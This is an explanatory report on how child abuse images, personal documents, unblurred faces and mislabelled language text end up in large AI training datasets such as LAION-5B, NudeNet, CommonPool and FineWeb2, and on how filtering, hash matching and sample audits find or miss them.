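Removing abuse images from a dataset stops the dataset from spreading them further. It may do much less to limit what a model can generate, because image generators can combine things they have learned separately. Kale and colleagues trained small models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, with no picture showing both. The models could still produce blonde people in glasses.

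A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to generate child sexual abuse material without having seen any. Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human therefore recommend removing all images of children from training data that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

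Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They first tried more than 20 ways of detecting children, using captions, the images themselves or ages estimated from faces. The best method detected 94% of the children but needed a lot of computing power. If 5% of the images in LAION-5B showed children, a filter with that detection rate would still miss about 17.5 million of those images.

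The team then trained image generators on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. Since generating CSAM would have been illegal and unethical, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They filtered out the concept "child," and "wearing glasses" took the place of sexual content. People judged whether the generated pictures showed a child with glasses and how old the child looked.

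Creţu and colleagues measured the protection by how many attempts a user needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Suppose a filter cuts *r* from 90% to 25%. A user who wants a 95% chance of success then needs only 11 attempts, up from 2. To keep someone who makes 1,000 attempts below a 5% chance of success, the filter would have to cut *r* to about one in 20,000.

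Filtering had a small measured effect. With the filtered models, a user needed at most 12 prompts to get an image of a child wearing glasses with high probability. That was up to about ten more than with the unfiltered models, according to Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*. The children also looked at least six years older. Creţu and colleagues call this limited protection for closed models, which users can only prompt through the company that runs them.

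Researchers found that filtering the training data gave no protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Even if the filter worked perfectly, a user could restore what it removed by training the model further. This matters especially for community-built datasets because open projects often publish their models too. Stable Diffusion's weights, for example, were released publicly.

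Filtering also changed harmless pictures. The filtered models had more trouble producing playgrounds. When asked for a mother, the unfiltered models often showed a woman with a baby, while the filtered ones left out the baby and made the woman noticeably older. A much broader filter can work better when users rely on prompts alone. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model whose makers removed all pictures of people and then could not get it to draw people, though few users would want an image generator with that limitation.

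A developer could object that glasses are a poor substitute for sexual content. Glasses are common and easy to draw, so a model may combine them with children more readily than it would combine two concepts that rarely appear together. The experiment also left glasses in the training data, whereas a cautious developer could remove adult sexual content too. Companies that run closed models can also filter prompts and outputs, which the study did not set out to measure.

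These are reasons not to apply the figure of 12 prompts directly to CSAM, but they don't show that child filtering is a sufficient safeguard. Removing sexual content is also hard, partly because people disagree about what counts as explicit. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2 without the images that LAION's classifier scored as most explicit, but researchers later showed that the model could still generate explicit pictures.

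### How much removal would be enough

Nobody yet knows whether removing nearly all of the unwanted images from a dataset would stop a model from learning to produce them. Kale and colleagues list this as one of 15 open problems in research on AI and child safety, giving 99.9% removal as an example. Complete removal is unrealistic because detectors make mistakes, the datasets are huge, and human reviewers can tolerate only limited exposure to such images.

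Kale and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that image generators need a critical number of examples before they can combine two concepts. If fewer images than that remained after filtering, an imperfect filter could be sufficient, at least until someone trained the model further. But even a very accurate filter can leave many images in a large dataset. If LAION-5B had 292 million pictures of children, removing 99.9% would leave 292,000.

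Researchers can look for the critical number using glasses and hair colour, but the law bars them from generating CSAM to check whether the same number applies. Hotlines are barred from running that test too. Police are allowed to run it but can lack the money or technical skill, according to Kale and colleagues, who ask lawmakers to let vetted institutions run such tests under secure conditions.

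## How abuse images were missed and found in LAION-5B and NudeNet

LAION's volunteers knew that a web crawl might contain child sexual abuse material, and they filtered for it before publishing the dataset. But they designed the filters themselves and did not check the images against a hotline's list of known abuse images. David Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory did that check in late 2023 and found that the filters had missed many known abuse images.

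### How LAION's filters worked

LAION described its filters in August 2021, when it released LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B. Its later statements about LAION-5B refer back to that description. According to Schuhmann's *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (2021), the team filtered the pictures with CLIP, the model it had already used to check whether each caption fitted its picture. The software compared each picture with a list of categories, some of them sexual, and tagged the pictures that seemed explicit or doubtful. It then deleted a tagged picture if the picture or its caption also seemed to involve children. LAION kept the other tagged pictures and published the tags so that users could exclude those pictures.

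The software therefore had to classify an abuse image correctly twice to remove it. If it wrongly rated the image as harmless at the first step, it never checked whether the image showed a child. Even if each step caught 80% of the abuse images that reached it, the two together would catch only 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

LAION also checked 3,456 samples from the finished LAION-400M dataset by hand. The software had tagged four of the twelve explicit samples and missed eight, and it had wrongly tagged 73 harmless ones, giving a recall of 33% and a precision of 5%. Twelve explicit samples are too few to estimate recall reliably (the true figure could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%), and the check leaves out whatever the filters had already deleted. But if the same share of pictures was missed across the whole dataset, it contained nearly a million untagged explicit pictures.

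Schuhmann concluded that explicit content, at under 1%, was rare enough "to make this not an issue". That may be fair for ordinary pornography in a research dataset, but even one abuse image is illegal and harms the child it shows. The hand check was also very unlikely to find one. At the rate Thiel's team later found in LAION-5B, a random sample of 3,456 would have about a 1 in 500 chance of including a suspected abuse image.

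The team called the filters "very conservative" and took some comfort from how many harmless pictures they deleted. But a filter that deletes many harmless pictures can still miss illegal ones, and the hand check had found many errors of both kinds in the tags. Schuhmann told Bloomberg in 2023 that he knew of no CSAM in LAION-5B but had not reviewed the data in great depth, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

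### The Stanford investigation

Thiel's team began work in September 2023 after a tip from another researcher, who had seen worrying captions in a public dataset (Fortune, 2023). The team already routinely screened social media posts with PhotoDNA so that its researchers would not store anything illegal. Thiel told Hendrix that PhotoDNA recognised none of the pictures from the tip. The team decided to look for a better way to search the dataset, though a curator might have concluded from this result that it was clean.

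The investigators started with the entries most likely to be explicit. To find them, they relied largely on the scores that LAION had published with each link, though those scores had not kept the abuse images out of the dataset. The Register puts the number of entries examined at more than 32 million, about half a percent of LAION-5B.

The team sent image addresses to PhotoDNA and passed any matches to the Canadian hotline C3P. C3P confirmed or rejected the matches, recorded the type of abuse, and noted when it could not tell from a picture whether the person was under age.

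Researchers then searched elsewhere in the dataset for pictures similar to the confirmed images. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the results for one segment of LAION-5B, where PhotoDNA had made 27 matches. The search produced 2,773 new candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of these to known abuse images, raising the segment's total to 115. The 88 matches came from only 43 different pictures, some of which appeared up to eight times.

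The team set up a temporary cloud environment and ran Thorn's classifier on pictures that PhotoDNA had not matched, to look for abuse images that no hotline had catalogued. C3P reviewed the highest-scoring pictures. Finally, the team checked the exact hashes in LAION's metadata against NCMEC's list.

The team reported the addresses to NCMEC and C3P to get the images taken off the web. Thiel published his findings on 20 December 2023, a day after LAION withdrew the dataset.

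### What the two totals count

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that the investigation found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside parties had validated 1,008. The report's wording, quoted in TheBlaze's *Child sexual abuse material found in AI training dataset*, shows that the larger number counts dataset entries. Two entries can lead to copies of the same photograph, so there were fewer than 3,226 different pictures, and neither total gives the number of children.

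The 1,008 also includes some pictures more than once. LAION (2024) describes this number as links that still worked and led to "CSAM" or "likely CSAM". Some of the other 2,218 suspected entries may also have been abuse images. Stanford University explains that C3P confirmed matches "where possible", and a picture can't be confirmed from a dead link.

The team deliberately began where abuse images were most likely to be, so multiplying either total by 200 to account for the other 99.5% of the dataset would not give a reliable estimate. The rest of LAION-5B probably contained them at a much lower rate, but nobody has measured that rate.

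### Why the true number was probably higher

About 30% of the links that the team tried were already dead. If a share *d* of the links to abuse images had died and the team found every image that was still online, then

original number = number found / (1 − *d*)

If 30% of the images had gone offline (*d* = 30%), the original number would be 1.43 times the number found. Thiel expects abuse images to disappear faster than ordinary ones, since websites and hotlines try to remove them. If half had gone, the original number would be double the number found. Applied to the full total of 3,226, the formula slightly overstates the original number, because the exact hashes could also match images that had gone offline.

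Thiel told Hendrix that the problem was perhaps 30% to 50% larger than the team could analyse, then gave a "gut feeling" that it was two to five times what the team had found. He did not say whether he meant the 1,008 validated instances, which would give about 2,000 to 5,000, or the 3,226 suspected ones, which would give about 6,500 to 16,000. Dead links alone could explain a fivefold difference only if 80% of the abuse images were no longer online.

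The report, as quoted by 404 Media, lists other reasons to expect an undercount: incomplete hash lists, the limited accuracy of the classifiers that flag unsafe pictures, and the team's lack of access to the pictures LAION had originally downloaded. New photographs do not match any hash list, and Thorn's classifier could find them only among the pictures the team chose to test. Thiel adds that the dataset included many intimate pictures shared without consent, and that it was often impossible to tell whether the person in them was an adult.

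LAION rejects estimates of "many thousands" of abuse images in LAION-5B. When it repaired the dataset in 2024, it compared the entries with more than 16 million hashes from C3P and the IWF, and with others that Thiel supplied. It found 2,236 matches, including Thiel's 1,008, and calls this an upper bound because many of those links are probably dead.

This upper bound covers only files that exactly match the lists. It excludes resized copies of known pictures and photographs that no hotline had seen. LAION also reasons that about 1,228 of the matched links were probably dead, because Thiel had not reported them as live. But Thiel's team examined only a small part of the dataset, so some of those links may have worked but never been tested. The real total is unknown, and Thiel's guess of up to five times is no more certain than LAION's limit.

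### Whether LAION could have caught them

Thiel told Fortune he had the impression that AI enthusiasts without much experience of safety measures had built the dataset. He told 404 Media that LAION did not appear to have consulted child safety experts when it designed its filters, and he called the filtering "an attempt that was not nearly enough". He thinks a child safety organisation could have helped LAION filter out all the known abuse images during the crawl.

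When it withdrew the dataset, LAION (2023) replied that it had developed and published "rigorous filters" before release and that it offered only links, not images. In 2024 it added that nobody can yet guarantee that everything on the public web is legal, and that a nonprofit with limited resources cannot clean it up alone.

LAION is right that nobody can guarantee that a web crawl contains no abuse images. Thiel's narrower criticism concerns images that hotlines had already identified, and LAION now largely accepts it. In its 2024 statement, LAION concludes that current filters alone are "not reliable enough" and recommends that anyone who builds a dataset from the public web get hash lists from organisations such as the IWF and C3P.

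Of the 2,236 matches in LAION's repair, at most 1,147 came from the IWF and C3P hashes. At least 1,089, or nearly half, came only from hashes that Thiel supplied after his own search. This suggests that if LAION had checked the dataset against the two hotlines' exact hashes before release, it would have removed many abuse images but missed many others. Perceptual hashing during the crawl would probably have caught more, so LAION could have removed a large share of the known images before anyone downloaded the dataset.

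Thiel points out that the developers of early Stable Diffusion models trained on a broad selection of LAION's data, including pictures that LAION had tagged as explicit. They could have left those pictures out without detecting any abuse images themselves. Stability AI, which says it used a filtered subset, told The Register that another company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version Thiel studied.

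### Abuse images in a dataset for detecting nudity

NudeNet, which is far smaller than LAION-5B, consists of more than 700,000 pictures collected from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. Researchers used it to train software that detects nudity. In October 2025, C3P announced that it had found nearly 680 pictures in the dataset that it knew or suspected to be sexual abuse or exploitation material, or other harmful images of minors.

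More than 120 of the abuse images found in NudeNet showed identified or known victims, including survivors from Canada and the United States, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. The Centre used image matching and manual review but did not look for abuse images that were new to it, so the real number may be higher, as with LAION-5B.

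Academic Torrents, a website for sharing research data, had offered the dataset since June 2019, so anyone who downloaded it could have had the abuse images on their computer for more than six years. By the time of the announcement, C3P had sent the website a removal notice and the images it identified were no longer available there, but this did not delete the copies researchers had already made.

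NudeNet was small enough for anyone with access to a matching service to screen in full. At PhotoDNA's default rate of five queries a second, checking its 700,000 pictures would take 39 hours, compared with 37 years for LAION-5B. The need was also greater, because about one in a thousand NudeNet pictures was known or suspected harmful material, while Thiel's suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million of LAION-5B. These rates aren't strictly comparable, since C3P's total for NudeNet includes harmful pictures that may not legally be CSAM, and Thiel's team examined only part of LAION-5B.

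C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited the NudeNet dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. It reviewed 50 and found that 13 had used the pictures and 29 had relied on the classifier or model. Researchers who used only the classifier did not need to download the pictures and could not have discovered the abuse images by examining the software.

These researchers were often working with a tool meant to make other systems safer. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* explains that the classifier automatically detects nudity in pictures, which developers need to do to filter explicit content out of a dataset or block it in an app. To train such a filter, someone has to collect many explicit pictures. If they come from the open web, the collector usually cannot tell how old the people in them were or whether they agreed to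 publication. A dataset for building safety filters can therefore be much more likely to contain abuse images than the general web data those filters will help clean.

Researchers could instead choose not to collect explicit pictures. Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, a forensics researcher at Purdue University, studies hands because they can help identify people in abuse images. She told 404 Media that she would not collect explicit pictures from an adults-only forum because she cannot verify the users' ages. She would refuse even though local police have given her law enforcement status for her work and she has access to a secure facility. Her approach leaves researchers with less data, which may make a classifier less accurate. Developers who still need explicit examples could look for pictures with documented ages and consent, or work with a hotline.

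C3P wants university ethics boards to ask where a project's training data came from and to require reasonable checks for abuse images. By asking, boards could have caught the problem in some of those 250 works, but only if they reviewed them. A board may not think to review a project that just downloads a public classifier. The centre also recommends that anyone distributing a dataset or model give users a way to report illegal content in it.

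### Screening in LAION's Big Video Dataset

In August 2026, LAION and its partners released the Big Video Dataset, which contains 1.3 billion links to videos and 80 million downloaded videos. Its authors include Schuhmann and Romain Beaumont, who both worked on LAION-5B. The release was a chance for LAION to follow the advice it had given other dataset builders two years earlier.

Hochlehnert and colleagues write that they "did not apply additional safety filters at the data collection stage" because the three platforms they used (YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion) already moderate harmful content. Their description of the later steps does not mention hash matching or a CSAM classifier. The filters they describe remove videos that are too short or too long, clips in which nothing moves, and black frames. People checked 134 video captions and 134 audio captions by hand, but only for accuracy.

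LAION's other pages contain nothing more about screening for abuse. In the release announcement, Hochlehnert and colleagues ask users to respect copyright and warn them about bias. The project's website, *LAION Big Video Dataset* by Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, has an ethics statement on the same subjects and limits the data to research.

LAION's publications suggest that its practice changed, but not in the direction it had recommended. In 2021 it wrote its own filters for illegal content, in 2024 it used hotlines' hash lists to repair LAION-5B, and in 2026 it relied on the platforms. The team may have done checks it did not describe, and the lack of documented screening is not evidence that the videos include CSAM.

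Relying on large platforms to remove illegal videos is defensible. LAION-5B drew on the whole web, including sites with no moderation, whereas 97% of the downloaded videos come from YouTube. LAION also collected many of the links long before it tried to download the videos, which gave the platforms time to remove illegal ones. About 40% of its 130 million attempted downloads failed, and some of those videos had presumably been taken down.

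But LAION had already seen the limits of platform moderation. Stanford University reports that the known abuse images in LAION-5B came from a wide range of sources, including mainstream social media. Platforms also keep removing content after it has been downloaded. If YouTube removes an abusive video next year, the copy in LAION's archive will remain until someone deletes it.

Videos are harder to screen than pictures. Platforms usually recompress uploads, and LAION cut many videos into clips, so the exact hashes it used to repair LAION-5B would miss most copies. Perceptual hashes of individual frames would work better. The computation should be manageable, since the team spent about 12,200 GPU hours captioning 300 million frames with a model, and hashing a frame takes far less computation than captioning it. LAION would still need a hotline's hash list in a compatible format. Unlike with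 LAION-5B, it already holds the files, so it could run this check without downloading anything again.

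## Auditing a large dataset from samples

Hash matching cannot count the passports or spam pages in a dataset, because nobody keeps a list of them to match against. Auditors instead inspect a small random sample and use it to estimate how many the full dataset contains.

### From a sample to an estimate

An auditor first decides what counts as a fault, then draws items so that each has the same chance of selection. People label every item drawn. If a share *p* of the *n* labelled items has the fault, the 95% confidence interval for the whole dataset is roughly

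*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Intervals calculated this way contain the true share for about 95 samples in every 100. Multiplying both ends by the size of the dataset gives a range for the number of items.

In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) audited text in Lombard, a language with about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. A native speaker read 100 random Lombard examples from HPLT 3.0, a collection of web text in almost 200 languages, and found only 12 usable. Allowing for sampling error, the usable share is probably between about 6% and 18%, or 90,000 to 295,000 of the 1.6 million Lombard entries in HPLT 3.0.

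The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so a hundred labels give the same precision for 1.6 million items as for 1.6 billion. Sampling therefore still works on datasets that would take centuries to read. But halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels, and the formula fails when the sample contains very few faults. An auditor who finds no faults in *n* items can conclude only that the true share of faulty items is probably below 3/*n*. If 100 items sampled from LAION-5B were all clean, the dataset could still contain 175 million faulty ones.

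The interval also accounts only for random sampling error and assumes that the labels are right. For *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) had speakers check samples for "unnatural" text, such as lists of search terms or obvious machine translation. They acknowledge that one Czech speaker labelled 34% of the text unnatural and another labelled 1%. Their interval for Czech, 24% to 30%, contains neither figure.

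Some questions are beyond any labeller. Someone looking at a photograph can see a face, but not whether the person agreed to its publication.

### Personal documents in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues used the smallest version of CommonPool, a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of the dataset. That was still far too many to check by hand, so software picked out candidates and people reviewed them. PaddleOCR extracted the text in the images, and Presidio, a Microsoft tool, searched that text and the captions for names, addresses and identity numbers. Many of the results were false positives, including random digits flagged as account numbers, so the researchers counted only what they had confirmed themselves.

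The auditors found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and children's birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition.

The researchers' most careful count was of résumés, in which they included cover letters. A keyword search found 3,770 entries, and 3,634 of the images could still be downloaded. Removing illegible, irrelevant and obviously fake documents left 805. The researchers then looked for each person online and matched 168 of the résumés, accepting a match only if at least three details agreed, such as job title, city and university.

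The sample is a thousandth of CommonPool, so the 168 résumés in it scale up to an estimated total of about 168,000 in the whole dataset. The researchers' interval is 136,000 to 200,000, slightly wider than usual because they made several estimates at once. Their headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of that range.

The true number is probably much higher. If all 805 documents belong to real people, the estimate rises to about 805,000. The researchers also searched mainly in English and in effect assumed that none of the pictures that failed to download were résumés.

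Many of these people probably put their résumés online themselves to find work. That is a weaker defence for including other people's details, and some résumés gave referees' contact details or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Twenty of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site, so deleting the original would not have removed every copy.

Some image files contained personal information that was not visible in the pictures. Cameras can save a photograph's location in its file, and CommonPool's download tool extracts this data. About 102,000 pictures in the sample had a location field. The researchers examined 5,000 of these and found precise coordinates in 28.6%, which suggests about 29 million such pictures across CommonPool.

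### Why face blurring missed so many people

To protect the people pictured, CommonPool's curators ran the free face detector SCRFD over the dataset before release and published the position of every face it found. The download script blurs those faces by default.

In the curators' own test, SCRFD had a recall of 90.5% and a precision of 75.9%. It missed about one face in ten, and about a quarter of what it marked was not a face. Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, did better, with a recall of 93.8% and a precision of 86.1%. Hong and colleagues think the curators may have chosen SCRFD because it is fast and free.

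A recall of 90% still leaves a great many faces in a dataset this large. If a fifth of CommonPool's pictures show a face, the number that the detector misses is roughly

12.8 billion × 0.2 × (1 − 0.905) ≈ 240 million

This figure is rough because the curators' test may have counted faces rather than pictures. Hong and colleagues measured the missed faces directly by running Rekognition on 100,000 random pictures. It found a face in 1,445 pictures where SCRFD had found none. The researchers looked at these and found that 854 showed real people, 357 showed drawings and 234 showed no face at all. Scaling the 854 up to the full dataset gives an estimate of 109 million pictures of real people that SCRFD missed, with an interval of 100 to 119 million.

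The estimate is a minimum because it leaves out faces that both detectors missed and pictures in which SCRFD found only some of the people. Rekognition found extra faces in roughly 1,500 pictures where SCRFD had already found at least one.

Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels (20 by 20) and would be hard to recognise, but many others were clear. Of the 854 pictures, 52 came with a name, 155 with a location, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. Scaling up from those 48 gives an estimate of about 6 million pictures of young children with unblurred faces in CommonPool, or between 4.5 and 8 million after allowing for sampling error.

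The curators could have accepted more false alarms to find more faces, since blurring part of a car or a tree does little harm. Models they trained on blurred pictures performed about as well as models trained on the originals, so they had some room to blur more.

Better detection would not have stopped a user who wanted the faces. The script downloads the original picture and blurs it on the user's computer, and the user can turn off the blurring in the settings. The published face positions also make it easier to extract the faces. Blurring doesn't change the caption, which can still include the person's full name and religion.

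### What volunteers found in multilingual text

Text researchers had shown several years earlier how much a small sample can reveal. For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers checked 205 corpora from five widely used web datasets. Each corpus covered one language or language pair. The volunteers marked up to 100 random lines from each corpus as usable, in the wrong language, or not language at all. In corpora of translated sentences, they also marked wrong translations.

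Fifteen of the corpora had no usable lines in the sample, and fewer than half the lines were usable in 87 of them. Much of the text labeled Hawaiian in mC4, a Google dataset, was Twi, a language spoken in Ghana.

The check took little time. An English speaker could check 100 well-formed English sentences in less than two minutes. A volunteer who did not know a sample's language and had to rely on dictionaries and web searches might need two hours. Even at two hours each, one person could have checked all 205 corpora in about ten working weeks. Volunteers who did not know the language were also fairly reliable. On one of the translation datasets, they agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time about whether a line was usable.

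The datasets' curators had barely looked at individual lines. Kreutzer and colleagues found only one exception, an earlier version of ParaCrawl, whose makers had checked several languages. Curators had instead tested models trained on the data, mostly in widely spoken languages where the text was good.

Overall averages also hid the problem. Kreutzer and colleagues found that an average of 72% of lines in mC4 were usable when every language had the same weight, but 93% when languages were weighted by size. A line drawn at random from mC4 has a 63% chance of being in one of its eight largest languages, where the data is nearly perfect. To assess the Hawaiian data, an auditor therefore has to sample it separately.

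### How newer corpora check themselves

*MADLAD-400* (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google researchers checked their next large multilingual dataset before releasing it. Two of them read 20 documents in each of 498 languages, most of which they did not speak. The researchers dropped 79 languages, mainly because the text was mostly noise or there was hardly any of it. Reading 20 documents is enough to catch a corpus that is mostly bad, but even if all 20 look fine, up to about 15% of the rest could be bad.

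Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), most of them at Hugging Face, designed filters for the *FineWeb2* dataset that adjust to each language automatically. They also compiled lists of words that are common in one language and rare in others. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the listed words. They removed these documents from those languages, except some whose web addresses pointed to the right language. A manual audit of three languages found that this raised the share of correct text by almost 30% in some cases.

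The team also looked through text in more than 500 languages, then counted sources and found that in 70% of FineWeb2's language sets, most documents came from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. Filtering cannot fix this, but users can take it into account.

HPLT 3.0 reported a more systematic check in 2025. Native or fluent speakers inspected an average of 348 documents in each of 23 languages, and Oepen and colleagues published an interval for the rate of each type of fault. Between 66% and 75% of the Bosnian documents were in the wrong language, usually Serbian.

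Lombard was not among the 23 languages. Signoroni and Rychlý published their audit seven months later, and their results for other datasets were no better than those of 2021. Only 7% of the CulturaX sample was usable, and nearly all the rest was bot-written Wikipedia stubs. In NLLB, which lists 8.7 million pairs of Lombard and English sentences, only 1% of the sample was usable. Most of the usable text used Western Lombard spelling, so a corpus could pass a quality check and still contain almost nothing that Eastern Lombard speakers would write.

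Much of this comes from software that misidentifies languages. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 80 people to label the language of web text, producing a test set for 109 languages. They used it with five older test sets to compare eight language identifiers, and concluded that the older tests overstate accuracy on web text for many languages. However, they selected the pages using existing identifiers, so their own sample omits text that none of those programs recognised.

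AI agents can now do part of an audit. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 search and counting tools to explore the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2. The three runs cost between $2.21 and $2.84 each. A native speaker then labelled samples of what the agent had flagged, mixed with random documents, without knowing which were which.

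All three runs found a network of machine-generated pages that had passed FineWeb2's filters and made up 1.4 million documents, or 5.3% of the Slovak text. The speaker's labels supported six of the agent's seven findings. The seventh was a set of pages that the agent had judged to be machine-translated, but only one in 14 was faulty, about the same rate as in the random documents.

The agent was no better than simple sampling at discovering faults. When the same model read 300 random documents, for $1.22, it also spotted the network, because a sample of that size contains about 16 of the network's pages. The agent added an exact count and a test that anyone can rerun on the whole Slovak corpus in under a second. Having the model label every document instead would cost between $12,000 and $90,000 each time.

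These tests catch only the patterns someone wrote them to catch. The speaker's labels show how much of the flagged text was bad, but not how much bad text the tests missed.

### Faults too rare for a random sample

If a share *p* of a dataset has some fault, a random sample of *n* items contains at least one faulty item with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including one, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. The table applies this to faults that auditors have measured, assuming that a person spends ten seconds on each item and works eight hours a day, 220 days a year.

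| Fault | How common | Sample needed | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page from the machine-generated network in Slovak FineWeb2 | 1 in 19 | 55 | 9 minutes |
| Picture in CommonPool with a face that SCRFD missed | 1 in 117 | 350 | 1 hour |
| Résumé of a traceable person in CommonPool | 1 in 76,000 | 228,000 | 79 working days |
| Validated abuse image in LAION-5B | 1 in 5.8 million | 17 million | 27 years |

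The last row uses the 1,008 validated cases among LAION-5B's 5.85 billion entries. After 27 years of work, the auditor would probably have found about three abuse images, too few for a useful estimate of the total. An estimate accurate to within 20% would require finding nearly 100 cases, which would mean sampling about 560 million pictures, almost a tenth of the dataset.

LAION-5B probably contained more than 1,008 abuse images, which would make them easier to find. If there were five times as many, a sample of 3.5 million images would probably include at least one. That is still too many to check by eye, and most people cannot lawfully search for such images.

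Finding no illegal material in a sample is weak evidence that the whole dataset contains none. If abuse images occurred at the rate of the validated cases, even a sample as large as the one Hong and colleagues used would have about a one in nine chance of containing none.

Finding rare illegal items takes a targeted search like the one David Thiel's team ran, but the results of such a search can't be scaled up to the whole dataset. The résumé count combined a targeted search with a random sample. Software searched the entire sample, and people checked only what it found. Scaling up that count gives a minimum estimate for the whole dataset, because the software will have missed some résumés.

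### Who pays for audits

Public research money and unpaid work support many of these audits. The European Union's Horizon Europe programme funded HPLT, and EU projects and the Slovak education ministry supported the Slovak audit. Volunteers labelled text for CommonLID, and those who completed at least 100 documents could become co-authors of the paper. Google's own staff read the samples for MADLAD-400.

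For a small sample, finding a reader for every language is usually much harder than paying for the work. Checking 348 documents in each of 200 languages, at 30 seconds a document, would take about 580 hours. Oepen and colleagues say that the number of documents they checked in each language depended on which annotators were available.

Curators of large text datasets inspect samples before release more often than they did in 2021, but still for only a minority of the languages. For HPLT, speakers inspected about one language in eight. FineWeb2's formal audit covered three of its 1,868 combinations of language and script. According to Šuppa and colleagues, FineWeb2's makers asked users to review the languages they care about.

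When audits are left to outsiders, the results arrive late. Hong and colleagues, most of them at universities, downloaded their sample two years after CommonPool's release. By then, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool, more than two million times.

An early check helps only if the curators act on it. Google left out 79 languages after reading its samples, but LAION published LAION-400M even though it had checked by hand and found that the software missed most of the explicit samples.

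## Search tools, opt-outs and complaints from outside

Curators who publish a dataset before anyone has looked at most of it rely on outsiders to find what they missed. In its 2024 statement on repairing LAION-5B, LAION called an open approach "the most effective and safe one" because anyone can look inside the data and help improve it. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument in *The Stack* for BigCode's dataset of source code, because researchers can investigate it and report problems to the maintainers. This works only if outsiders find the faults and curators act on their reports.

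### What outsiders found in LAION's data

LAION released LAION-400M in August 2021 with a public search page, and users soon complained that ordinary searches brought up pornography. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe tried the page that September and found that words such as "Asian", "aunty" and "big" returned pornographic pictures, some showing rape (*Multimodal datasets*, 2021).

The search software might have been favouring such pictures, so the researchers also downloaded the metadata for all 414 million entries. They picked out the entries whose captions contained particular words, then counted how many had a sexual term in the caption or web address.

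| Word in caption | Entries | With a sexual term | Of these, tagged explicit by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 (1.4%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 (8.6%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 (9.9%) |

The list of sexual terms was crude. It included "hot", which a plain text search also finds in "photo" and "hotel", so the counts are probably too high, and some of the untagged pictures may have been harmless. But within weeks of the dataset's release, the search page had shown that it contained a lot of pornography.

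Google's developers audited LAION-400M while building the image generator Imagen and found pornography and racist slurs, according to the Stanford report quoted by 404 Media. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a later audit by Birhane, Prabhu and others, compared LAION-400M with the English part of LAION-5B and found that hateful content was nearly 12% more common in the larger dataset.

In June 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) reported 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B. One showed a two-year-old touching her newborn sister and came with both girls' names and the hospital's location. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 photographs in July, including a frame from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted" to keep it out of search results.

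The organisation reviewed less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B, or under 5,850 entries. If it had picked them at random, finding 170 photographs of Brazilian children would imply that the full dataset held at least 170 million. It must have looked where such pictures were likely to be, so its counts, like Stanford's, can't be used to estimate a total for the whole dataset.

LAION says Human Rights Watch wrote to it on 30 May 2024, and it confirmed the finding on 1 June. It received 399 links and removed all those that matched entries in the dataset, although it could confirm that only some contained private information. In September, Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the photographs were gone from the new release. Human Rights Watch counts 720 children, perhaps partly because one picture can show several, but neither organisation explains how this total relates to the 399 links.

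Human Rights Watch says it could do this research only because the dataset was open, and David Thiel told Hendrix the same about his search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION's argument for openness therefore holds up well when it comes to finding faults.

### Warnings about abuse images

LAION's record of acting on reports is worse. In 2021 a researcher asked on LAION's chat server how the group handled illegal material. Lead engineer Richard Vencu replied that LAION had tried to remove it but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out". Birhane and colleagues published their audit of LAION-400M that October, and the following year LAION released LAION-5B, which was 14 times as large.

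In August 2022 someone reported a LAION-5B entry to Hugging Face because it seemed to refer to paedophilia. One of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead but that they had removed the entry anyway because of its caption. Alex Champandard, the AI researcher whose tip started the Stanford investigation, told 404 Media that he found the seven-month delay "highly questionable". He had also found an entry with a Spanish caption that appeared to describe child exploitation. Thiel told Hendrix that the person who tipped him off had been unable to get anyone to act.

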